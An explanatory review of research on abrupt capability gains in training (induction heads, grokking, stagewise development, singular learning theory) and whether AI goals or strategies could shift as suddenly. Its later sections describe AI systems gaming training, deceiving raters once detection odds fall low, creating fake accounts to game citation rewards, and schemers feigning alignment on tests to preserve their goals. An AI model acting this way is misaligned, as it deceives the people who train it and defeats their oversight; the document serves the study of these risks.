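# Sudden capability gains in training and how abruptly an AI's goals can change

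## The question, and what "sudden" can mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network does well at some task. In some training runs, the network shows no sign of an ability for a long time and then acquires it within a short stretch. Some AI safety researchers infer that a model's goals could change just as quickly. For example, a model that has been doing the task its developers set might start gaming the training process within a small part of one run. Others expect goals to shift gradually, or to settle at a different time and through a different process.

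### Training in outline

Developers score what a network produces and adjust its weights to improve the score. When there is a correct answer, the score is a loss, which measures error and should fall. In reinforcement learning, the network takes actions, such as moving through a maze, and the score is a reward that should rise. A training step is one small update of the weights to lower the loss or raise the reward. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), calculates each step from a small batch of examples, and a run can take many thousands of steps. During a run, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can test separately.

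Language models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour with example answers, preferences between answers, or rewards. During training, the model forms circuits, which are groups of weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. "Induction heads" are a much-cited example of a circuit that can form quickly. They find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.

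### The cheese or the corner

A small experiment illustrates the difference between what a network can do and what goal it pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to run mazes. It earned reward only for reaching a piece of cheese, which was in the upper right corner of every training maze. An agent that heads for the cheese wherever it is would do just as well in these mazes as one that heads for the upper right corner and ignores the cheese. Both would make the same moves and earn the same reward, so reward alone would not favor either one during training, and an observer would have to move the cheese to tell them apart.

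An agent that runs smoothly to the empty corner after the cheese has moved can still navigate the maze, but it is pursuing something its designers did not intend. An agent that had lost its capability would blunder into walls instead. Langosco and colleagues call the first case goal misgeneralization. Their formal criterion requires that the agent earn low reward in the new mazes, and that its path be more probable if it is maximising some reward or other than if it is following a fixed rule with no aim.

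A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a route. A goal is what its choices systematically aim at across situations, including ones it never met in training. By this definition, a model can have a goal without wanting anything as a person does. A strategy is the way a model pursues a goal, and it can change while the goal stays the same. For example, a cheese-seeking mouse might follow walls at first and later learn to cut straight across.

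*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, uses a later version of the task, which traces back to a 2019 idea of Evan Hubinger's. In this version the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the experimenters can set the probability that it is placed at random instead. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) simplified the maze to an open 11-by-11 grid. Reaching the cheese earns 1 point, discounted for each extra move. With a discount factor of 0.95, cheese reached on the fifth move is worth 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 0.81. The grid allows only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could compute the best achievable expected reward exactly. Regret is how far a policy (the agent's rule for choosing moves) falls short of that reward. If the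 cheese is placed at random in one episode out of ten, a policy that always heads for the corner has a regret of at most 0.1, since it can lose reward only in those episodes.

A capable language model may know that it is in training, unlike a mouse in a grid. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "training gamers" for AIs that understand the process training them and aim for reward, meaning whatever feedback signal drives the updates. Schemers are training gamers that seek high reward in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Some schemers would do this specifically to stop training from changing their goals.

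Under these definitions, two different changes could look identical from outside. A model might acquire a new goal by coming to value reward for its own sake, or it might keep its old goal and change only its strategy, having worked out that scoring well is the way to protect that goal. Evidence that a model has started to game its training does not by itself show which change has happened.

### Why speed matters

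Suppose a developer tests a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. A shift toward gaming that takes 10,000 steps spans about ten checkpoints, and in most of them the new tendency is only partly developed. The developer can stop training, look for the cause and go back to an earlier checkpoint. A shift that takes 200 steps will probably fall between two tests.

The next test could still catch the fast shift if the changed model behaves differently when tested. But schemers, as Carlsmith points out, would pretend to be aligned on the tests meant to reveal their motives. Tests may then be able to expose only the half-changed models. Christopher Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has described one hope of this kind, that models may try to deceive before they can do it well, and that smaller models or earlier checkpoints might show it. That hope depends on there being an earlier stage when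 models attempt deception clumsily.

The loss curve is a poor way to detect sudden changes in a model. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory of neural network training, notes that the loss is effectively an average over many thousands of subtasks, so a circuit that appears suddenly and serves only one of them may hardly change it. A change of goal can be even harder to detect. If the cheese is always in the same corner, a mouse could switch from seeking cheese to seeking the corner without any change in its reward.

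### Four senses of "abrupt"

In discussions of AI, "abrupt" often means that a change takes few training steps. The transition width is the amount of training between the start and end of the change, for example from when it is 10% complete to when it is 90% complete. Whether a width counts as short depends on what it is compared with. Two thousand steps is only 0.2% of a million-step run, but a developer who tests the model every hundred steps could test it about twenty times in that period. Graphs with a logarithmic axis for training steps can also make a long change look sudden, because they squeeze later steps together.

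"Abrupt" can also mean that a small change in the weights produces a large change in behaviour, however many steps it takes. Carlsmith raises this as a difficulty for one route to scheming. SGD proceeds by increments, and on this route each increment has to improve reward, so it is an open question whether any such sequence leads from a non-schemer to a schemer. A small change might be enough if the two are close together in weight space, but if they are far apart, training has to pass through many models in between, each scoring a little better than the last. The number of steps is not a reliable measure of distance, because large updates move the weights a long way in few steps. A slow drift can also eventually trigger a large change in behaviour.

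"Sudden" can also describe a difference between models of different sizes. A large model may have an ability that the next smaller one lacks, although no single model has changed. Olah observes that these "abrupt changes" tend to occur over tenfold changes in computing power, which leads him to expect a bit of continuity. But he notes that something like the formation of induction heads can change a model quite fast within one training run. He considers abrupt changes in safety properties "very possible" and does not claim to be confident either way.

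Finally, a change may be abrupt only to observers. A tendency that grew steadily while nobody measured it looks sudden when someone first does. The mouse is an extreme case, because its goal doesn't change at all. It reaches the cheese in every training maze but walks past it once the cheese has been moved, which surprises observers even though its weights are the same both times.

The dispute over goals is mainly about training steps and weight changes, so "sudden" below means sudden relative to one or the other. Jumps between model sizes and observers' surprise are only indirectly relevant.

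### Three meanings of "phase transition"

People who expect sudden change often borrow the term "phase transition" from physics, where it describes changes such as water freezing. This has caused confusion, and an exchange from 2023 shows why. Timaeus, a research organisation that applies a branch of statistics called singular learning theory to AI safety, introduced itself in a post titled *Announcing Timaeus*. It hoped that detecting and understanding phase transitions would lead to tools for preventing dangerous capabilities, values and behaviours from developing. The post took it as established that phase transitions occur in neural network training, but treated their frequency as unknown.

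A commenter asked whether anyone had established this outside toy models. The commenter agreed that many larger networks have S-shaped loss curves, where the measured quantity stays flat, changes quickly, then levels off. But the shape of a curve doesn't establish its cause. The commenter suspected that the curve associated with induction heads had a simpler cause, namely that the computation has several components that are of little use without each other.

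For example, suppose two components have strengths a and b, their useful output is the product ab, the target is 1, and the loss is (1 − ab)². Training pushes a in proportion to b(1 − ab) and b in proportion to a(1 − ab). While both are tiny, neither gets much of a push. As each grows, it speeds up the other, and progress slows again only when ab nears 1. Over training, ab follows an S-shaped curve, even though the equations are smooth and there is no outside trigger.

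Murfet, who established the research agenda that Timaeus pursues, replied by separating two stricter notions. One is a dynamical transition, in which a training run spends some time under the influence of one critical point, a place where the loss surface is level and updates nearly vanish, and then moves to the influence of another. In the clearest case the loss shows two plateaus, though in larger systems they may be hard to see. The two-part example qualifies because it starts near a = b = 0, where both pushes vanish, and ends where ab = 1. The commenter accepted that such toy cases are dynamical transitions, and wanted writers to say whether they are describing the shape of a curve or making a claim about the mechanism behind it.

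The other notion, the Bayesian phase transition, concerns an idealised learner that never settles on one set of weights. It spreads its belief over all possible weights and revises the spread, called the posterior, as data come in. A Bayesian phase transition is a sudden shift in which region of weight space the posterior favours. Elliott and colleagues extended the theory from prediction to reinforcement learning. To leading order, each region around a solution has a "free energy" of

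F = nG + λ log n

and the posterior concentrates where F is lowest. Here n is the number of episodes seen so far, G is the solution's regret, and λ is its local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of complexity taken from the geometry of the regret around it. Roughly, a solution has a low LLC if a large volume of nearby weights does almost as well.

In the mouse example, suppose the corner-seeker has 0.1 more regret than the cheese-seeker, and the cheese-seeker's LLC is higher by 20 (an invented figure) because it has to locate the cheese before approaching it. The formula then counts 0.1n against the corner-seeker and 20 log n against the cheese-seeker. The logarithmic term is larger at first but grows more slowly, and the two are equal at about 1,460 episodes. The switch is steep because the odds depend exponentially on the difference between the terms. The posterior odds are about 660,000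 to 1 for the corner-seeker after 1,300 episodes, and about 250,000 to 1 for the cheese-seeker after 1,600. In general, the critical number of episodes n* satisfies n*/log n* = (difference in LLC)/(difference in regret), so the switch comes later when the wrong goal adds less regret.

Actual training uses SGD, which follows a single path through weight space and keeps no posterior. In 2023 Chen and colleagues conjectured a link between SGD and the Bayesian theory, which they called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It says that wherever training moves from one plateau to another, there should be a corresponding Bayesian phase transition between the same two regions. Murfet told the commenter that, with enough data, the Bayesian counterpart could be ruled out mainly if the new solution did not have the higher LLC, which researchers can estimate. He conceded that Bayesian phase transitions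 were not yet established in non-toy networks, though he was reasonably confident that they exist. By February 2024 Timaeus was using the term "developmental stages" and expected enough of the important structure in networks, though not all of it, to form in discrete stages. As of November 2026 Elliott and colleagues still describe the precise relation between the posterior and the outcome of SGD as an open problem. They use the theory to make predictions that can be tested on trained agents.

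The formula also implies that more data can move the posterior from a simple goal to a more complex one only if some episodes reward the two goals differently. If the cheese never leaves the corner, the two mice have equal regret, the term in n cancels, and the simpler solution keeps its advantage however long training lasts.

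## What the capability findings show

Researchers disagree about whether an AI's goals will change suddenly, but they draw on much the same experiments on capabilities. Induction heads are a good place to start because they form in both toy and ordinary language models, and researchers have worked out how the finished circuit operates in small models.

### Induction heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

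An induction circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie" again. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head has recorded at the position of "Curie" that "Marie" came just before it. In the later layer, the induction head finds the position whose record matches the current token and raises the probability that "Curie" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, even a random pair that never occurred in training. A single ordinary layer cannot do this, because the induction head uses information about what preceded each earlier token, which another head has to supply first.

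Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, including small models with one to six layers and full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. The gap was under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) early on, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window in every model with more than one layer. One-layer models never formed them and gained little in-context learning.

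For the large models, this window was about 1–2% of training. Its exact width is uncertain because each large model had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, spaced at doubling intervals. One fell at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next, for most models, at about 4.3 billion. The change can be timed more precisely in the small models, which had a checkpoint every 50 steps over a run of 10,000 steps and about 10 billion tokens. It came at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, a span of about 2,000 steps, or 40 checkpoints, and a fifth of the run.

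Olsson and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning. In one, they changed the architecture so that a head could use information about the preceding token when computing attention, which allows induction heads to form in a single layer. One-layer models then gained in-context learning, and two-layer models gained it earlier than before. In another, they removed individual heads from small trained models. In models built only from attention heads, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had MLPs (layers that process each position separately), the removals showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning but only suggested that they account for most of it. The team did not run removals on the full-scale models, where the evidence is mainly correlational. Other circuits made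 of several heads might form at the same time and also contribute.

### Smooth parts and a sudden whole

The change is probably this fast because neither head lowers the loss much without the other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested this on a two-layer transformer. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could not succeed by memorizing each character's label. For a while it guessed between the two labels shown and was right half the time. Then, over about 200,000 training steps, its accuracy jumped to 99.99%.

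The team then repeated the training with parts of the circuit "clamped", meaning that they supplied the finished output of those parts from the first step and left the network to learn the rest. Clamping the previous-token layer shrank the jump to about 75,000 steps. Clamping everything except the copying of the label to the output removed the jump, and the loss declined smoothly from the start.

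A series of such runs revealed three interacting parts: passing information forward from the previous token, matching the current item to an earlier one, and copying the answer. Each part improves smoothly when the other two are in place, and the S-shaped curve appears when all three have to develop together. No part has to be complete before the others can start. At least in this small network, the result supports the commenter's 2023 suspicion that the curve came from components of little use alone.

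The circuit's parts also explain some differences in timing. Matching took longer to learn when the data had more kinds of character, but copying did not, while having more labels delayed copying and not matching. Either change delayed the jump of the whole circuit.

### Grokking

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training examples and getting new ones right. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it in small transformers trained to fill in tables of mathematical operations. Many of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 is next to 6.

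The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and approached perfection only near 1 million. The rise looks steep on the published graph because the step axis is logarithmic, but it took about 900,000 steps, nine times as long as the wait before it.

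Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a network during the delay before it generalizes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch (a pass through the training data).

The trained network turns addition into rotation. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It then combines the two inputs with the school identity

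cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

and its counterpart for the sine. Finally, it scores each candidate answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With the lowest frequency alone, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from five frequencies, the multiples 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one about −2. Removing any of the five frequencies damaged performance, while removing everything else slightly improved it.

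Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished circuit, they could measure how much of it was already present at earlier checkpoints. They tested how well the network did with only the five frequencies kept. They also deleted those frequencies and tested how well it still did on the training pairs, which shows how far it relied on memorised answers.

Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, the rotation circuit grew steadily and accounted for more of the network's performance on the training pairs, although the training and test losses both stayed flat. The test loss fell suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers. An observer watching only the losses would therefore have noticed this drop but not the 8,000 epochs of gradual growth before it.

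Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, drove the network both to build the rotation circuit and to drop memorisation. Once a network fits its training data, the loss does little to change the weights, but weight decay continues to favour solutions with smaller weights. The rotation circuit gives the same answers on that data as memorisation does, with smaller weights.

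*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same phases in networks that learned other operations from group theory, though the phases partly overlapped. But these measures are of limited use as a warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the drop would come.

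### What speeds or slows grokking

Without weight decay or some similar constraint, the networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok at all. The division run of Power and colleagues had no weight decay and still generalised, though extremely late, so it is not indispensable in every setting. Several studies from 2026 put numbers on its effect. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports 293 runs in which the delay was roughly inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay and to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived a similar rule mathematically for simple linear models and found that modular addition follows it:

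delay ∝ (1 − β)/(ηλ)

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and β is the momentum, the share of past updates that carries over into the next update. Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports a more direct intervention, which varied the overall size of the weights. This changed the time to grokking about 19-fold, while varying the learning rate changed it about 2-fold. Networks with artificially large weights still generalised eventually, so a long delay can look like a permanent failure if the run stops too early. That possibility matters when interpreting *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), which treats weight decay as a threshold for the formation of the rotation structure.

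Architecture also affects how fast networks generalise. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) studied how the position of layer normalisation changes a network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Layer normalisation is a standard operation that rescales the signals inside a network to a common size. On addition modulo 113, networks generalised fastest with normalisation just before the MLP. Their explanation is that an MLP can memorise by exploiting the size of its input, and normalisation prevents this.

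The same operation did harm when it was applied only to the signals that decide where each head attends. The network then failed to generalise within 10,000 epochs, probably because attention could vary less in how sharply it focused, making it harder to combine both numbers. The main variants nevertheless ended with similar rotation-based solutions, and their internal features changed continuously throughout training. Architecture affected the time needed to reach a solution more than the solution itself.

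A network can learn an algorithm without this delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the mathematical tasks where it had first appeared. When Nanda and colleagues gave their network enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply some way into training. An ability can therefore appear suddenly without a long period of memorising first.

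### Stages in a small language model

Measuring progress as Nanda and colleagues did requires a full understanding of the finished circuit. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the local learning coefficient (LLC), which can be estimated without that understanding. They trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. At each checkpoint, they moved the weights at random near their current values and recorded how much the loss rose. A small rise means a low LLC and a simpler solution. They marked a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve briefly levelled off, then used separate tests to find out what had changed.

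In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. From then until step 6,500, it learned common phrases of three or four tokens and began to use word position. Previous-token heads started to form between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Induction heads started to form between steps 8,500 and 17,000, and in-context learning improved during the same period. The team found no significant change in the final stage.

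The groundwork for the induction circuit began before these dates. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later form the circuit had already begun to write to and read from shared internal channels. This was not yet visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns. As with grokking, the internal change started well before the behavioural one.

A second model, with about 50,000 weights, had to infer a linear rule from examples and apply it to a new input. It acquired this ability between steps 1,000 and 40,000. From then until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but slowly became worse on unusually large ones. Such inputs were rare in training, so the training loss did not reflect this decline.

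A stage in this sense can be long and gradual, because the LLC marks where one period of change gives way to another, not how fast the change happens. Hoogland and colleagues expect gradual changes to be more common in larger models. They found similar stages when they repeated the training from different random starting weights, but do not claim that other architectures or data would produce the same ones. They also leave open whether changes in the LLC cause the changes in structure or only accompany them. In one stage, the LLC fell while the previous-token heads were forming. The usual theory, in which solutions become more and more complex, does not explain this.

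### A jump in grammar

BERT is a language model that learns by filling in masked words. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained it three times from different random starting weights. In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. As the fall began, some attention heads came to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Slightly later, the model became better at telling grammatical sentences from nearly identical ungrammatical ones.

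Chen and colleagues found that the jumps in capability remained when they used continuous measures. They were checking an argument by critics of "emergent" abilities that many jumps are artefacts of pass-or-fail scoring, which makes a steadily improving model seem to leap when it crosses the pass mark.

They also tested whether the grammatical heads were necessary by penalizing attention between grammatically related words. The jump never happened when the penalty applied throughout training. After 100,000 steps, accuracy on the grammar test was 67%, compared with 74% for the normal model.

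A few thousand steps of a temporary penalty early in training could bring the later jump forward or prevent it, depending on when the penalty ended. Lifting it after 3,000 steps made the jump come sooner and larger than normal. At around 6,000 steps, models still under the penalty began to adopt an alternative strategy for predicting words. If the penalty lasted well beyond that point, the grammatical heads formed late and weakly, and if it lasted longer still, the jump disappeared. Lifting the penalty while the alternative strategy was taking hold produced the worst models.

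### Sudden, regular and sensitive

The changes differ greatly in how many steps they take, but less in their length relative to the training that came before. This comparison is rough because the start and end points in the table come from different measures.

| Change | Start | End | End ÷ start |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning, large models (Olsson and colleagues) | 2.5 billion tokens | 5 billion tokens | 2 |
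| Induction heads, 3-million-weight model (Hoogland and colleagues) | step 8,500 | step 17,000 | 2 |
| Grammar, BERT (Chen and colleagues) | step 20,000 | step 30,000 | 1.5 |
| Drop in test loss, modular addition (Nanda and colleagues) | epoch 9,400 | epoch 14,000 | 1.5 |
| Generalisation, modular division (Power and colleagues) | step 100,000 | step 1,000,000 | 10 |

Each of these changes lasted thousands of steps or more. A developer who tested every few hundred steps would have seen models partway through the change in every case. One who saved checkpoints only at doubling intervals could have missed most of the transition.

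A change can also be sudden and still happen on schedule. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in the same window in models that differed a thousandfold in size. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they trained each model once and gave most of them the same text in the same order. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, put the regularity to a harder test by varying the training settings. They found that the number of updates before the heads begin to form is approximately

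U = 573,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of text passages in each update and C is the length of a passage in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and the times varied little between random starting weights.

For passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that the heads will appear after about 2,800 updates with 16 passages per update, or about 1,300 updates with 128. The larger batch therefore requires fewer updates but more tokens, about 170 million instead of 46 million. A developer who knew the formula could save extra checkpoints around the expected time.

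Suddenness is different from sensitivity to the details of training, which is how much a small difference in the set-up changes the timing or outcome. Induction heads form suddenly and at a predictable time, but whether they form at all can depend on fine details of the data. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it the second time. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, the heads formed if the same token followed 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time.

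Grokking is consistent across random starting weights, but its timing depends heavily on the amount of training data. In one task that Power and colleagues studied, with about 25–30% of the table available for training, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. Other settings also affect the timing. *ExPLAIND* (2025) describes a different transformer that learned addition modulo 113 and reached 100% test accuracy at step 1,939, far sooner than the network of Nanda and colleagues.

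None of these results settles whether a change in timing also changes the final model. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether models that form induction heads early end up with the same abilities as models that form them late. The BERT experiments suggest that they might not, since a penalty that lasted too long left the model with a different strategy.

### What the cases have in common

Each of these tasks has a clear measure of success. There is one correct sum and one correct label, and a language model's prediction can be scored exactly against the word that actually appeared. Researchers could therefore tell when a model had gained an ability, and in the simplest cases they could write down the algorithm behind it.

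In every case, the training objective also favoured the new algorithm. Ordinary text repeats itself, so a circuit that copies earlier patterns lowers the loss, and tracking grammatical structure helps a model fill in missing words. Grokking fits this description only if the objective includes weight decay. Memorised answers already give an almost perfect training loss, but the pressure towards smaller weights favours the general method.

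The networks also usually started from random weights, so they had no earlier version of the ability to modify. The handwriting experiment was a partial exception, because a separate pretrained network processed the images. The closest finding here to a change in an already trained network is "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when training continues on too small a dataset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that Varma and colleagues explained grokking in 2023 as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, then predicted this reversal and confirmed it.

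## The case that goals and strategies can change abruptly

The capability experiments measured what networks could do but not their goals, so researchers who expect goals or strategies to change just as abruptly need a further argument. They have offered three main ones. The first is about competition between simple and complex rules, the second is about how structure forms inside a network, and the third is about how small an edit might turn a harmless goal into a dangerous one.

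### When a complex rule overtakes a simple one

In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt proposes two principles for predicting what future models will do. The first is that if an ability would lower the training loss, later models will probably acquire it, even if current ones show little sign of it. The second is that as models grow and train on more and better data, complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones.

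His main example is step-by-step reasoning. Very large models do better when they write out the steps, while small models do better answering directly because they make mistakes in long chains of steps. In this case people made the switch by changing how they asked the question, but a switch can also happen inside a model, as when a grokking network replaces its memorised answers with the general method.

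Steinhardt applies this to deception, which he defines as fooling or manipulating a human supervisor instead of doing the task, because doing so earns equal or better reward. The definition doesn't require intent, so a model that hedges on a question with a clear answer because raters prefer hedging counts as deceptive. More blatant deception, such as making up facts, is riskier for the model because raters who notice it will mark it down heavily. It benefits only a model that can nearly always avoid detection.

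Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if nobody notices, and a deceptive answer gets 1 if somebody does. If p is the chance of going unnoticed, deception and honesty earn the same when

6.5p + 1(1 − p) = 6

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. A model that could succeed 90% of the time would never try stark deception, and one that could succeed 92% of the time would always try it. A small gain in skill would therefore produce a complete change of behaviour, with no mild or clumsy stage beforehand for developers to notice.

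Steinhardt adds that the real change would be less abrupt, because success rates vary from one input to another and a model would deceive only on inputs where its chance of success exceeds 91%. For example, suppose its success rates are spread evenly over a band 20 percentage points wide. With an average of 80%, no input would be above the threshold. With an average of 85%, about a fifth would be, and with an average of 90%, nearly half.

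The threshold also depends on how well honest work scores. If a task is so hard that an honest answer scores only 4, deception earns a higher score on average once it succeeds 55% of the time. By this reasoning, stark deception should appear first on tasks that a model cannot do well honestly, and developers could look for it there.

Steinhardt's threshold relates deception to a model's capability, and he expects the steep rise as models and datasets grow. Whether the change would also take few training steps depends on how the model responds once deception earns more than honesty. At a success rate of 92%, deception earns an average of 6.06, only 0.06 more than honesty. A model that learns purely by trial and error would respond slowly at first to such a small advantage, and if it has stopped trying deception, it may not discover the advantage at all. A model that estimates its own chances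 of success and acts on the estimate could switch much faster.

Success rates could also jump because a model's circumstances change. Steinhardt expects deception to become easier as models learn more about their raters' blind spots, hold longer conversations and gain the ability to act on the internet. A model that earns reward for citing outside evidence might create fake accounts, post an answer on a forum and link to it. A model that can only write text can't do this, so giving it internet access might move it past the threshold without any change in its weights.

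The research Steinhardt cites on reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward, includes both sudden and smooth patterns. In 2022, Pan and colleagues found that reward hacking emerged in agents with more training, larger networks or finer control over their actions. Gao and colleagues found that year that the amount of reward hacking followed smooth mathematical laws. Steinhardt thought it more likely than not that emergent deception and long-range planning would both lead to reward hacking in future models, but he did not claim the change had to be sudden.

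In his example, the model's goal need not change. A model that had always aimed for high ratings would do honest work while that scored best, then switch to deception once deception scored better. The threshold model therefore mainly supports the claim that strategies can change abruptly.

### Structure that forms in transitions

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed studying networks by following how their internal structure forms, one phase transition at a time. They drew on Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, the source of the idea of a Bayesian phase transition. Their proposal became the research programme of Timaeus.

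The team's working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in transitions to make them useful for organising the study of networks. If so, values and deceptiveness might form this way too, and researchers who detected such a transition could intervene or stop the training run. The proposal based this possibility on what the team expected of structure in general, and gave no separate evidence about values.

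The researcher John Wentworth commented that the case for the proposal was stronger than presented. He argued that a model changes slowly and continuously between transitions, so observers can see where its behaviour is heading and have plenty of time to react. Extrapolation fails at the transitions, which he considered the most important points to detect for that reason. His argument would hold even if transitions were rare, since a single unexpected change of goal could matter more than many gradual changes elsewhere. It is a reason to look for transitions, but it is not evidence that goals change during them.

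*Towards Developmental Interpretability* includes a list of four ways the programme could fail:

- Transitions might be too infrequent. Large structures such as induction heads would form in them, but a network would acquire almost everything else gradually.
- They might be too frequent, happening almost constantly in some part of the network, with no good way to pick out the important ones.
- They might be too large, involving so much of the network that researchers would have to interpret all of it again each time.
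- They might be too isolated, producing structures that researchers could not combine into an understanding of the final model.

Only the first case would seriously weaken the inference to goals. In the other three, a goal could still change suddenly, but researchers would have trouble finding or understanding the change. The team thought there was substantial evidence against transitions being too large. For example, networks can perform very well even when training can adjust them in only a few directions.

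Later work suggests that transitions are more common than loss curves imply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method called POLCA, which breaks down the changes in loss on individual training examples and groups examples with similar histories. The groups correspond to concepts that the model learned abruptly, though the overall loss showed no matching change. But a sharp overall change can also be the sum of many gradual ones, according to the same review.

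Researchers have also made little progress on detecting transitions in advance. As with the progress measures for grokking, the evidence for the LLC comes from analysis after training, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that nobody had yet used it to predict a transition. In the 2023 discussion, Murfet noted that training and test performance lag behind a transition, and that complexity measures seemed to detect it earlier, at least in toy models. He did not know whether they would detect it early enough to catch a structure starting to form.

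Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, considers the programme one of the most interesting in the field but questioned its focus on transitions. She thinks a theory of how networks generalise to new situations would be more valuable, whether or not they learn to do so through transitions. She also pointed out that the programme's theory does not yet explain what is special about neural networks among the many kinds of model it covers.

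Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied the theory more directly to alignment in *You Are What You Eat*. They imagine developers who express what they want in a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, so that fully aligned behaviour gets the lowest possible loss. Aligned behaviour may still be complex, because it must respect many exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A simpler solution might produce compliant behaviour on most training examples without the intended aim. As in the mouse example, an ideal Bayesian learner can prefer the simpler solution at first and switch to the aligned one as data accumulate.

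In this example the sudden change is an improvement, and the danger is that training stops too early. But by the same reasoning, the change could be for the worse if the developers' reward had a flaw. If gaming the reward scored better than honest work but was more complex, the learner would start with honest work and switch to gaming once it had enough data.

The argument carries over to real training only if SGD's preference among solutions changes in roughly the same way as the ideal learner's. To support this assumption, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll and colleagues, in which transformers had to infer a linear rule from examples. The networks first approached a general solution, then ended up with a memorising one that had a higher LLC, moving from simple to complex as the theory predicts. But neither solution was a goal, and we can't infer from their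 order how quickly a network moves between them.

### From coins in this episode to coins for all time

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger argues that training might need to change only a little in a model to produce a schemer. He describes a model that picks up proxies early in training, which are goals that usually lead to reward but aren't exactly what the developers want. For example, its goal might be to get gold coins in the current episode, but with a faulty idea of what counts as a coin. As training continues, the model also learns about the world, eventually including the training process and what it rewards. By then, it has learned more about how to score well than its proxies lead it to use.

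SGD could close this gap in two ways. It could replace the proxies with a pointer to what the model has already learned about the training objective, so that the model aims directly at that objective. Or it could keep a proxy but remove its time limit, so that the model's goal becomes getting gold coins "forever onwards". The model would then be a schemer. It would reason that, for now, it should do whatever training rewards, so that it survives with its goal intact and can collect coins later. Its reward would rise immediately because it would be using everything it had learned about scoring well.

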